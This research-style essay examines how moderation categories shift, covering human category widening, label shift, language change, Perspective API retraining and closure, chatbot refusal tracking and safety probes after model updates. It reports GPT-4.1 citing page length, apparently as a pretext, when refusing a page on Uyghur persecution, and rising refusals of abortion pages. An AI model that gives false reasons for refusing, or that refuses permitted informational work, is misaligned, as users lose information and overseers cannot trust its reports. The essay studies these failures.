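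Range-frequency theory predicts that changing the range could cancel the widening. Albrecht and Spektor report that Levari tested this in 2022 by extending the range of the category that was becoming rare, which reduced or eliminated the widening. This is good evidence that comparison with other cases matters, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* found that a theory about how people adjust their cutoff could also predict the size and timing of the shift. Range-frequency theory alone also doesn't explain why feedback reverses the direction of the shift. People may both compare each case with the others and try to correct their own rate of "yes" answers.

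### Why an accurate learner should do the opposite

A learner that minimizes its mistakes should often apply a category less readily when that category becomes rare. For example, the message "I will find you" could be a threat or part of a game between friends. If a forum receives 500 abusive and 500 harmless messages, and 10% of each group are messages like this one, then 50 of them are threats and 50 are playful, so the chance that any one of them is abusive is 0.5.

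Now suppose that abuse falls to 100 messages in 1,000 while the mix within each class stays the same, a change called label shift. There are then 10 threatening copies and 90 playful ones, so the chance that a copy is threatening falls to 0.1, although the words are the same.

Bayes' rule gives the general form. Write π for the old share of abusive messages and π′ for the new one. The odds that message x is abusive are

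P(abusive | x) / P(harmless | x) = [P(x | abusive) / P(x | harmless)] × [π / (1 − π)].

Label shift changes only the second bracket on the right. Taking logarithms and subtracting the old equation from the new one gives

new log-odds = old log-odds + log[π′ / (1 − π′)] − log[π / (1 − π)].

Every message's log-odds therefore move by the same amount, the change in the log-odds of the base rate. When abuse falls from 50% to 10%, its odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the odds for every message are divided by nine:

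| Old score | New score |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 |

If false alarms and misses are equally bad, the learner should label a message as abuse when the chance of abuse is above 0.5. After the fall in abuse, only messages that used to score above 0.9 meet that threshold, so the category narrows. A classifier already in use will keep giving scores that are too high until someone adjusts or retrains it.

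For moral categories, the correction applies to doubt about facts that the text does not reveal, such as whether the sender is joking, but not to disagreement about a message that everyone understands. If seven in ten raters consider "Okay, grandpa" abusive when they know exactly what the sender meant, a fall in the number of threats elsewhere is no reason to change that share.

The correction also assumes that mild and severe abuse become rarer together. Suppose a forum receives 500 abusive messages, of which 400 are blatant and 100 are borderline, and 500 harmless messages, of which 100 are borderline. A borderline message then has a 0.5 chance of being abusive. If the blatant abuse disappears and nothing else changes, abuse falls from 50% to about 17% of messages, and the formula would lower the score of a borderline message from 0.5 to about 0.17. The correct score is still 0.5, because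 100 of the borderline messages are still abusive and 100 are still harmless. An accurate learner may therefore not need to move its boundary when only the clear cases become rare.

### Tests on neural networks

Albrecht and Spektor tested whether a simple neural network would widen a category as people do. They used an LSTM, a network that processes items in sequence and keeps some memory of earlier ones. Each item was a number between 0 and 1. Numbers above 0.5 were likely to belong to one category, and lower numbers to the other. The network trained on 500 items with the categories balanced, then on 500 in which 90% of the numbers came from the lower half.

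On a test set with the same imbalance, the network's precision for the rarer category was 0.99, so almost all the items it put in that category belonged there. Its recall was only 0.61, so it missed 39% of the category's members. Albrecht and Spektor concluded that the network favoured the more common category, which is the opposite of the human effect.

The reported figures don't clearly show that the boundary moved. If every number above 0.5 belonged to the rarer category, the test set of 999 items should have contained about 100 members of that category, but it contained 161. That is close to the 155 or so expected if the researchers assigned labels at random, with the rarer label becoming gradually more likely as the number rose. Some numbers below 0.5 would then belong to the rarer category by chance, and a network with its boundary fixed at 0.5 would miss them, giving it a recall of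 about 0.60. Its precision would be about 0.93, somewhat below the reported 0.99, so the network may have shifted slightly towards choosing the common category.

The test is also very limited. The network had a single hidden unit and judged a single number, a much simpler task than judging whether a sentence is abusive. It learned from correct labels, so its training was more like the human experiments with feedback, where people also narrowed the rarer category. Albrecht and Spektor acknowledge that other networks might behave differently. The mathematical argument is therefore a better reason than this test to expect accurate learners to lean towards the majority.

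Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) ran a more realistic test on language models in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They gave three open models long numbered lists of sentences and asked which ones were harmful. The sentences came from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, and 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of each list was harmful.

As harmful sentences became rarer, precision and recall both fell. The fall in precision is partly automatic. A model that finds 80% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has a precision of 89% when half the sentences are harmful, but only 30% when 5% are, even though its boundary has not moved. Recall, the proportion of harmful sentences that a model finds, doesn't depend on prevalence in this way, so its fall is more informative.

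At the other extreme, when half the sentences were harmful, the models became worse at recognising harmless ones. They performed best across both classes when about a quarter of the sentences were harmful. Both changes are the opposite of the human effect, since the models seemed more likely to call a sentence harmful when harm was common. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that the models have an implicit expectation of how common harm usually is. They also found that the number of sentences a model flagged was often close to the true number, even when it had flagged the wrong ones.

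These results come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and from lists of unrelated sentences. Each list was a separate test, so the experiments did not test a gradual decline in harm. But the results suggest that a model's judgment of a sentence can depend on the other sentences in the same input, even when the model itself has not changed. A moderation team that switches from sending comments individually to sending them in batches could therefore get different decisions.

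### Designs that bring the human effect back

The system around a classifier can widen a category even if the classifier itself has no tendency to do so. The simplest way this happens is that the system flags a fixed percentage of messages, perhaps because moderators have time to review only that many. Suppose a platform flags the 100 highest-scoring messages in every 1,000. If 100 are harmful, a perfect classifier makes no mistakes. If harm becomes rarer and only 20 are harmful, at least 80 of the 100 flags are wrong, however good the classifier is.

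The percentage rule works like a threshold that falls whenever harm becomes rare. If the forum with ten different messages always flags the top 40%, it flags exactly the four abusive messages on an ordinary day, when each of them arrives ten times in every 100 messages. If each abusive message instead arrives only once in every 100, and each of the six harmless ones arrives 16 times, the forum flags the four abusive messages, all 16 copies of the exam joke, all 16 copies of "Okay, grandpa" and four copies of "Nobody asked you". The lowest flagged score falls from 0.78 to 0.38, and 36 of the 40 flags are wrong by the raters' standard.

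The same rule narrows the category when harm becomes common. If 300 messages in 1,000 are harmful and the platform still flags 100, it misses at least 200. If people try to keep their rate of "yes" answers steady, as Lyu and colleagues suggest, they are following a loose version of this rule.

Scoring messages relative to each other has a similar effect. Suppose the forum rescales the scores in each batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and keeps its threshold at 0.60. In a batch containing all ten messages, "Okay, grandpa" gets about 0.46 and passes. In a batch where it is the worst message, it gets 1 and the forum flags it. A language model that picks the most harmful comments from each batch could make the same mistake, because every batch has a worst comment even if none is harmful. Including the same few examples of known severity in every batch would give the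 model something stable to compare against.

The human effect can also enter through the training labels. Platforms often remove blatant abuse automatically and send raters only the messages that the classifier is unsure about. Those raters rarely see clear cases and may never learn whether their labels were right. People tend to widen a category under these conditions. If the raters begin to label milder messages as abusive, a classifier that accurately learns their labels will learn the wider boundary too. The experiments support the claim that people widen the category, but the effect on classifiers is inferred from how they learn. A model that trains on its own labels can create a feedback loop without raters.

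A platform could counter this by mixing clear cases back into the raters' queue. Lyu and colleagues suggest something similar for medical experts, who would get immediate feedback on inserted cases with known answers. They note that the effects of such occasional feedback were still unknown. Too much feedback might also lead raters to miss rare abuse, as it does in visual search. For abusive comments, the platform must also decide which answers are correct, so feedback would keep raters close to the platform's boundary even if that boundary is a poor one.

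## When language changes and the classifier does not

A platform can leave its classifier unchanged for years while people invent insults, give old words new meanings and attack new targets. The classifier's decision boundary stays the same, but its accuracy can fall because it receives different messages or because people come to understand the same message differently.

### How each change causes errors

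| Change | Example | Usual error | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People coin an insult | "Spring mountain philosophy", a Chinese phrase from 2024 that mocks people who scheme against the common good | Missed case | Covariate shift |
| An ordinary word gains an abusive sense | "Gammon", a kind of ham, becomes a political insult | Missed case | Mostly covariate shift |
| Abuse turns to a new target | Commenters blame a group for the coronavirus | Missed case | Covariate shift, often with a rise in the share of abuse |
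| A group reclaims a slur | Members use it among friends | False alarm | Concept shift |
| An insult becomes praise | "Sick" or "wicked" | False alarm | Concept shift |

Older classifiers miss new words because they score text using a fixed vocabulary. In their study of a German newspaper, Justen and colleagues represented each comment only by its use of 3,000 frequent words and two-word phrases, so an insult outside that list could not affect the score. A language model can guess an unfamiliar term's meaning from context, but it may guess wrongly. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model whose training data ended in October 2023 on a message containing "spring mountain philosophy". The model made up a meaning for the phrase and misjudged the message.

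*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", which became an insult. Recipes for gammon are still harmless, and hardly anyone wrote "the gammons are furious again" before then. This is covariate shift, because new kinds of message appear while the old ones keep their labels. Concept shift affects only messages that fit both senses, such as "What a gammon."

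When a slur is reclaimed, a message's meaning can change while its wording stays the same. Suppose nine in ten people who post a greeting containing a slur mean it as abuse. Years later, nine in ten are members of the targeted group greeting their friends. The probability that the message is abusive has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, but the frozen classifier still gives its old score. If the classifier's input also included who was writing, this would be covariate shift, since friendly and hostile uses would count as different inputs.

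### Tracing a word's senses over a century

To test for these errors, researchers need to know which words have changed. The breadth measures used to study concept creep average over all of a word's uses, so they do not separate an insult from an ordinary sense. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) provides a lexicon that separates the harmless and derogatory senses of 19 English words, including "snowflake", "ratchet", "curry" and "shill".

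The researchers started with 21,263 entries from nine lists of offensive words. They kept words that have both a derogatory and a neutral sense in Wiktionary and that appear in two large collections of text. One holds about 50 million American newspaper articles from 1770 to 1964, and the other about 50 million online posts from 2001 to 2024.

The researchers then used language models to narrow the list of 2,503 words. Because models tend to judge a word by its present meaning, they hid each word and showed a small model only its definitions, which left 522 candidates. They then asked two Gemini 3 models to pick out the hateful words, once as an early twentieth-century linguist and once as a modern one. A word picked in only one role had possibly changed its meaning. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their words, so the researchers ran each model ten times, kept the 23 words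 that both models had produced at some point, and removed four by hand.

A model playing a historical linguist is a weak substitute for historical evidence. The prompt gave "snowflake" as an example of an inoffensive word, so part of the answer was already in the prompt. The lexicon also treats "swine" as a neutral word that later became derogatory, although English speakers have called each other swine for centuries. The word counts can't settle such cases because they combine all senses of a word. "Snowflake" appears 10,836 times in the newspapers and 1,923 times in the modern posts, but nobody counted how many of these uses refer to snow. The lexicon is more useful for testing moderation systems, which should allow "snowflake" in a weather report but flag it when it is used as an insult.

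All 19 words moved from harmless to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, because newspapers rarely printed slurs and many of the modern posts come from extremist forums. The lexicon therefore can't show how often insults become less offensive or groups reclaim them.

### False alarms on reclaimed slurs

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that some of the people it targets have reclaimed. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, and about 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed. The systems' agreement with the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. All nine systems did worst on language reclaimed by Black people. The guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, though its makers designed it for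 requests to chatbots rather than social media posts.

Most of these errors are more likely to come from missing information about the speaker than from outdated training data. The reclaimed uses are decades old, and the models must have been trained on many examples of them. The community members answered on the assumption that the author belonged to their group, but a moderation system usually has only the text, and more recent training data would not tell it who the author is.

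ShieldGemma, a Google guard model, applies a written policy. When Chance and Chang changed that policy to exempt reclaimed language, the model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. However, the average probability of a violation fell for derogatory posts too, by 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became no better at telling the two apart. The larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests it may have improved slightly, but much of the effect resembles that of a higher threshold for flagging posts, which also lets more real abuse through.

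### Testing classifiers on later text

Studies of ageing classifiers usually report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In an early test described by Justen and colleagues, Florio and colleagues (2020) trained two models on 4,000 Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on Italian tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Over those six months, F1 fell by 0.227 for a model based on the neural network BERT and by 0.284 for a simpler one. Di Bonaventura and colleagues cite this study and one by Jin and colleagues (2023) as evidence that such declines occur across models and languages.

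Justen and colleagues asked how much of this problem ordinary testing hides. Researchers often split their data at random, so the training and test comments come from the same period, but a classifier in use has to classify comments written after its training data. They compared the two situations using 256,173 comments from November 2018 to June 2020, of which professional moderators had rejected 16,850. They trained one classifier only on comments from the first year and another on the same number of comments from the whole period, then tested both on the same unseen comments from the last eight months.

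The classifier trained on the whole period had an F1 of 0.632, and the one trained on earlier comments had 0.590. The gap varied by month:

| Test month | Trained on earlier comments | Trained on the whole period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.04 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.01 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.12 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.10 |

The gap grew sharply when the pandemic became the main topic in the comment section. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in January and February, then 3,019 times in March and April.

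The gap between the classifiers is better evidence of ageing than the fall in either column, because both classified the same comments. The second classifier also lost 0.12 between November and June, even though a third of its training data came from the test period. Its older data may explain part of that loss, but the comments may also have become harder to classify, or the share that moderators rejected may have changed.

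An ageing classifier can also mislead people who use it to measure trends. In *Stronger Together*, Wong (2025) trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that other researchers had collected by 2017 using a list of offensive keywords. Wong then applied it to 10,000 New Zealand tweets a month from June 2018 to May 2023, and the results showed offensive language becoming less common. Meanwhile, a group monitoring disinformation in New Zealand reported that online hate against LGBTQ+ people was growing.

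The classifier may have missed newer forms of abuse, which would look like a decline. But the monitoring group used data from several platforms and Wong used only Twitter, so both trends could be real. The classifier found no hate speech, even in the first months, so it was probably poor at recognising it from the start.

### Did GPT-4o get worse at finding hate?

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on about 3,000 Reddit posts, scoring the models separately for each year from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, while its F1 on other posts stayed near 0.74. Most of the other models also did worse on hateful posts over time. The researchers suggest that models rely on older associations between words and so fail to recognise newer ones.

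This explanation does not fit GPT-4o well, because its training data run to October 2023 and every post in the test is older than that. A simpler explanation is that F1 depends on how common hateful posts are. The paper does not give their yearly share, but the scores of a much weaker model, FLAN-T5-small, provide an estimate. It caught no hateful posts in any year, apparently because it called everything harmless. If h is the share of harmless posts, such a model's score on them is

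F1 on harmless posts = 2h / (1 + h).

FLAN-T5-small's score rose from 0.671 in 2017 to 0.828 in 2022, so h must have risen from about 50% to 71%. Combining these shares with GPT-4o's two F1 scores gives an estimate of its errors:

| GPT-4o | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| F1 on other posts | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Hateful share of posts (estimated) | 50% | 29% |
| Hateful posts caught (estimated) | 81% | 81% |
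| Other posts wrongly flagged (estimated) | 31% | 36% |

GPT-4o seems to have caught the same proportion of hateful posts in both years. If its false alarm rate had stayed at 31%, the fall in the share of hateful posts would still have lowered F1 from 0.76 to about 0.63, four fifths of the decline. Extra false alarms account for the rest. A model that failed to recognise new insults would instead miss more hateful posts. The extra false alarms may also be due to chance, since the published scores for 2017 are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts.

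The posts are also a poor record of changing English. Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) collected them for *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*, taking comments in languages spoken in and around Singapore and removing those written only in English. About four fifths of the comments were in Indonesian. The English version is apparently a machine translation, which could easily lose new slang. The labels mark "online attacks", most of which were aimed at individuals rather than social groups.

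Haber and colleagues collected comments up to the end of August 2022 and had annotators label them afterwards, so the annotators judged comments from 2017 by a later standard. Using one standard for every year helps isolate changes in language, but it prevents the experiment from detecting a change in what people consider abusive.

Random samples from different years would make a better test. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) took a random sample of all tweets posted on 21 September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and found that the prevalence of hate speech varied substantially across them. Repeating this every few years would help separate changes in language from changes in how common hate speech is.

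### Swapping in new words

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested new vocabulary directly, using 341 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair were identical except that a recent coinage such as "doomscrolling" replaced an older term with the same meaning. GPT-4o changed its label in 9.4% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 in 14.9% and Perspective in 2.9%. Since the meaning stayed the same, these changes are inconsistencies, but the figures do not separate new misses from new false alarms. Replacing one old word with another might also have changed some labels, but the test did not include such pairs.

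The researchers then compared how the 20 models ranked in these two experiments with how they ranked on four fixed hate speech benchmarks. Seven of the eight correlations were negative, between −0.07 and −0.31, and the other was 0.19. Every 90% confidence interval included zero, so the results don't establish that models with better benchmark scores perform worse when language changes. They suggest that the benchmarks don't predict performance on these posts well, though differences in language and labelling, as well as the passage of time, could explain that.

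More recent models recognise many more new terms. Cui and colleagues tested 490 toxic Chinese sentences containing words or phrases that had acquired a harmful meaning, such as "Android" for a person of low status. They also tested ordinary sentences without such terms:

| System | Toxic sentences with new terms caught | Accuracy on ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 5.9% | 73.9% |
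| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 91.8% | 91.8% |

The three language models differed widely on new terms, probably because some had more recent knowledge. General skill at judging toxicity does not explain the differences, since the models did about equally well on ordinary sentences. Gemini 3 Flash did not simply flag every unfamiliar term, because its overall accuracy implies that it passed about 97% of the harmless sentences containing them. Qwen3-Max's score may be too high, since the researchers used that model to build the lexicon and write its example sentences. Any model, including Gemini 3 Flash, which dates from November 2025, will have the same difficulty with words coined after its training.

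### What retraining recovers and what it risks

In the German study, including comments from the test period in the training data raised F1 by 0.04 overall and by 0.12 in March 2020, which gives a rough idea of how much performance fresh data can recover. A newspaper would probably gain less, because it cannot train on comments that have not been posted yet.

A classifier can look up new words instead of being constantly retrained. Cui and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to search the web for unfamiliar terms, and the share of toxic sentences it caught rose from 62% to 93%. The same training without search raised the share to 88%, so most of the gain came from the training examples. Search helped more with terms the original model had not known, raising detection from 85% to 94%.

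Retraining can also make a classifier flag harmless uses of a word. If nearly all the new examples of "gammon" are insults, the classifier may start to flag gammon recipes. To prevent this, Cui and colleagues trained their model on 511 harmless sentences with new terms as well as 484 toxic ones.

Adding more training examples does not help if they are the wrong kind. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested four successive versions of a classifier trained on sentences that people wrote to fool it. From the first version to the last, its score on the HateCheck benchmark rose from 0.62 to 0.95, but its average score on Reddit posts barely changed, from 0.60 to 0.59.

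Some platforms may drop old data when they retrain so that the classifier does not learn outdated associations. This could remove examples of old insults that people still use. In a second test, Justen and colleagues trained classifiers on separate four-month blocks of comments. F1 fell by as much as 0.31 on later blocks, but classifiers trained on later comments lost little or nothing on earlier ones. Leaving out older comments was therefore a small problem over 20 months, though it could be a bigger one over a decade.

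Fresh labels also reflect the current raters' standards, and Mou and colleagues cite research showing that judgments of abusive language, too, shift between labelling sessions. If the current raters are stricter than the earlier ones, a retrained classifier will learn the new insults and also begin to flag old messages that it used to pass. Both changes would improve its accuracy against the new labels, so accuracy alone would not show that the boundary had moved.

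## When the provider retrains the model or rewrites the policy

Many platforms send each message to another company's model, and that company can change the model without telling the platforms. Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, Perspective, is the best-documented case because researchers published many of its old scores, and others later compared them with new ones.

### What Perspective counted as toxic

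Perspective opened in 2017 as a free service and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. About 50 used it to measure how toxic online discussion was, and 61 used it to evaluate language models.

Perspective publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions for raters joined these two conditions with "or", so a comment that met either one could be rated toxic. If 20 comments in 100 are rude, 15 are likely to drive someone away, and 10 are both, the public definition covers 10 comments and the rating instructions cover 25. A site that chose Perspective for its public definition therefore got a wider category from the start.

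The claim about people leaving is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Toxic comments may keep some people reading even if they drive others away.

The scores are hard to interpret too, because Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless. Even if a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean only a 50% chance on a forum where one comment in ten is toxic, after correcting for label shift.

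Jigsaw retrained the model repeatedly. It had good reason to, since slurs and coded insults change, but users could not stay on an earlier version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group and warned that it could not announce them all. A site's category could therefore widen or narrow even if the site kept its threshold at 0.8.

### The same prompts, scored again

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the combined effect of several years of updates to Perspective. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 web sentences that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Its creators had split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation and scored these texts with Perspective before September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February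 2023, counting any score above 0.5 as toxic.

| | Published scores (2020) | New scores (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score of a prompt | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of prompts scored as toxic fell by about 46% (the paper's text gives 49%, which does not match its counts). The texts and the threshold were the same, so the category had narrowed. However, 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic, so Jigsaw had not simply lowered every score.

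These figures probably exaggerate the narrowing. The collection contains 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, picked using Perspective's scores, although very toxic sentences are rare on the web. Choosing sentences for their high scores gathers many that the old version had mistakenly scored too high, and almost any new version would score some of those lower. But scores also fell for texts that weren't chosen this way, such as the output of a language model using UDDIA, a method for making such models less toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues averaged the highest of 25 scores for each prompt. This average was 33.2% in the originally published results and 23.6% a few months later.

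Retraining Perspective also distorted comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, used Perspective to score each model's output around the time the model was added, so different models were scored by different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models in April 2023, when HELM had been running for about six months. The share of output scored as toxic changed for only 13 models, but 24 changed rank in the ordering from least to most toxic. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd because its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

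Some researchers stopped relying on Perspective for this reason. *Whispering Experts* (2024), a study of how to reduce toxicity in language models, switched to an open classifier because Perspective offered no fixed version. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used Perspective to compare political parties but not to measure change over time. Perspective's scores showed no overall trend, unlike the study's main measure, which came from GPT-4.1. The study attributes the missing trend to retraining and to Perspective's weak coverage of languages other than English. Retraining can explain it only if different versions of Perspective scored texts from different years.

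### A narrowing that corrected a mistake

Early versions of Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Fortune (2017) reported that "I am a gay black woman" received a toxicity score of 87%.

Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a lesson for software developers, describes a Jigsaw model for detecting toxic comments. The model had performed well on its test data, and Jigsaw had checked the raters' labels. A second audit found that most of the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model had learned to treat the identity terms themselves as signs of toxicity. It could have learned this even if every label was correct, and test data with the same imbalance would not have revealed the problem. One remedy is to add harmless sentences containing those terms to the training data.

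In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) compared version 1 of the toxicity model with version 5. They inserted different identity terms into the same template sentences and measured how well each version separated toxic sentences from harmless ones. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", while version 5 performed more evenly across the identity terms.

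Template sentences are a limited test, but other researchers found similar errors in more varied text. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”* describes a test of 198 phrases in English, French and German. Comments that began "as a Black person" or "as a gay" were much more likely to score as toxic than the same comments when they described the writer in other ways. Hartmann and colleagues also cite later studies in which Perspective flagged too much LGBTQ+ content and African-American English.

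The model labelled less text toxic after Jigsaw corrected its handling of identity terms, and it labelled fewer prompts toxic by 2023, but only the first change has a public explanation. Anyone can see why a high score for "I am a gay man" was wrong. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the later changes, which may include further corrections, new failures to recognise abuse, or both. If Jigsaw had kept old versions available, researchers could have repeated earlier measurements even after it corrected its mistakes.

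### The end of the service

Perspective will remain in service until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that AI capabilities have evolved and that there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to another service.

After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to check an old score or produce a new one. This will affect language model development as well as comment sections, because developers used Perspective to label and filter training data and to grade the resulting models. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare a new classifier with these scores, but the scores do not show how Perspective would have judged a new comment.

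Perspective's closure will itself move the boundary of what counts as toxic on sites that still use it, because no replacement will match it completely. *Whispering Experts* compared several public classifiers with Perspective, and the closest reached an agreement of 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Perspective labeled 55.7% of the test texts toxic. If the replacement labeled about the same share toxic, the two would label roughly 17% of the texts differently. A site could adjust its threshold to keep the number of flags the same, but it would still flag some different comments.

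### Watching chatbots from outside

Chatbots don't output a toxicity score that outsiders can compare over time, so researchers count refusals instead. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system called AI Watchman to do this, described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They took 401 social topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages about these 421 topics.

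Every two weeks, AI Watchman prompts each chatbot to repeat each page. It also submits the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier that screens text for harmful content. It uses the same version of each page every time, so a change in refusals cannot come from a change in the text.

| System | Share of pages refused or flagged, 2025 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% |
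| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% |

GPT-5 was OpenAI's newest model at the time, and its lower rate fits the company's statement that GPT-5 refused less. The difference may have little to do with harm, though, because 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the two rates would be about 1.2% and 1.1%. But the stated reason may not be the real one. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page about the persecution of Uyghurs, citing its length, although it repeated longer pages in more than 380 other cases.

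Dai and colleagues also observed two sudden increases in refusals that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no increase. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20% because it began to refuse the pages "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The refusals cited dangerous procedural details and medical dosages. About a week later, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion reached 30%.

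A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, so the researchers repeated four of the requests to GPT-4.1 100 times each:

| Page | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker, for comparison | Not refused | 0 |

These runs show that GPT-4.1 was consistently refusing the abortion pages by then. They don't directly show that it used to refuse them less, because the researchers had made only single runs before the increase. Those earlier runs are still evidence, because if GPT-4.1 had always had a 75% chance of refusing a page, it would have repeated that page three times in a row less than 2% of the time. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals about abortion probably increased.

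The evidence about Israel is weaker. Each topic has about ten pages, so the increase from 20% to 60% is only about four more refusals, and the researchers do not report repeating those requests. GPT-4.1 was also inconsistent in general, refusing 173 pages on some dates but not on others. With 421 topics and several systems, a few large jumps could occur by chance.

Dai and colleagues suggest political causes for both increases. News coverage of the war in Gaza was intense in late August, and on 3 September the Texas legislature passed a bill that lets people sue distributors of abortion medication. Their only evidence is the timing, and they acknowledge that they are speculating and that a technical update or random variation could also be responsible. For example, a provider might make a model more careful about medical dosages in general, which would affect pages about abortion medication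 even if the provider had made no decision about abortion.

### When the model underneath a classifier changes

An update can also move the boundary of a classifier that nobody has retrained. Some safety classifiers read a language model's hidden states instead of the text itself. Researchers call such a classifier a probe. It costs little to run because the language model has already done most of the work. A simple probe gives message x the score

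s(x) = w · z(x) + b,

where z(x) is the list of numbers that makes up the hidden state, w contains a weight for each number, and b is a constant. If the provider replaces the language model, z(x) changes for every message, but the probe keeps its old weights and threshold.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN'T BELIEVE IT'S NOT ROBUST*, trained probes to detect toxic comments from the hidden states of two Qwen models, using 10,000 comments, half of them toxic. They then simulated a model update by adding random noise to the hidden states. A small amount of noise reduced the probes' AUC (the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one) from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The probes' average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and they made 72% of their mistakes with high confidence. An operator who monitored only confidence could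 therefore miss the failure.

Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as turning each list of numbers by about 1 degree, but their formula implies a much larger change. They scaled each list to a total length of 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of its 896 numbers. The noise therefore has a total length of about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6,

which turns the list by about 31 degrees. Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the formula behind it. In one test they added the same small vector to every list. This should shift all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost unchanged, but the AUC still fell to about 50%. The researchers acknowledge that real updates may behave differently from their noise, and they list the size of real drift as unknown.

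In tests, real updates have damaged the ranking of messages much less than simulated noise did. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them to later models built from the same bases. Some of these were distilled models, trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. Distillation rotated the hidden states by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, similar to the simulated noise, but the AUC never fell by more than 0.015. The ranking probably held up because a real update moves the hidden states of similar messages in similar ways, while random noise moves each one differently.

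However, the boundary can move even when the ranking stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model without changing the probe or threshold. In 18 comparisons covering 16 updates, false alarms at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. In the most extreme case, switching from Mistral 7B's base model to its chat version raised the false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by only 0.006.

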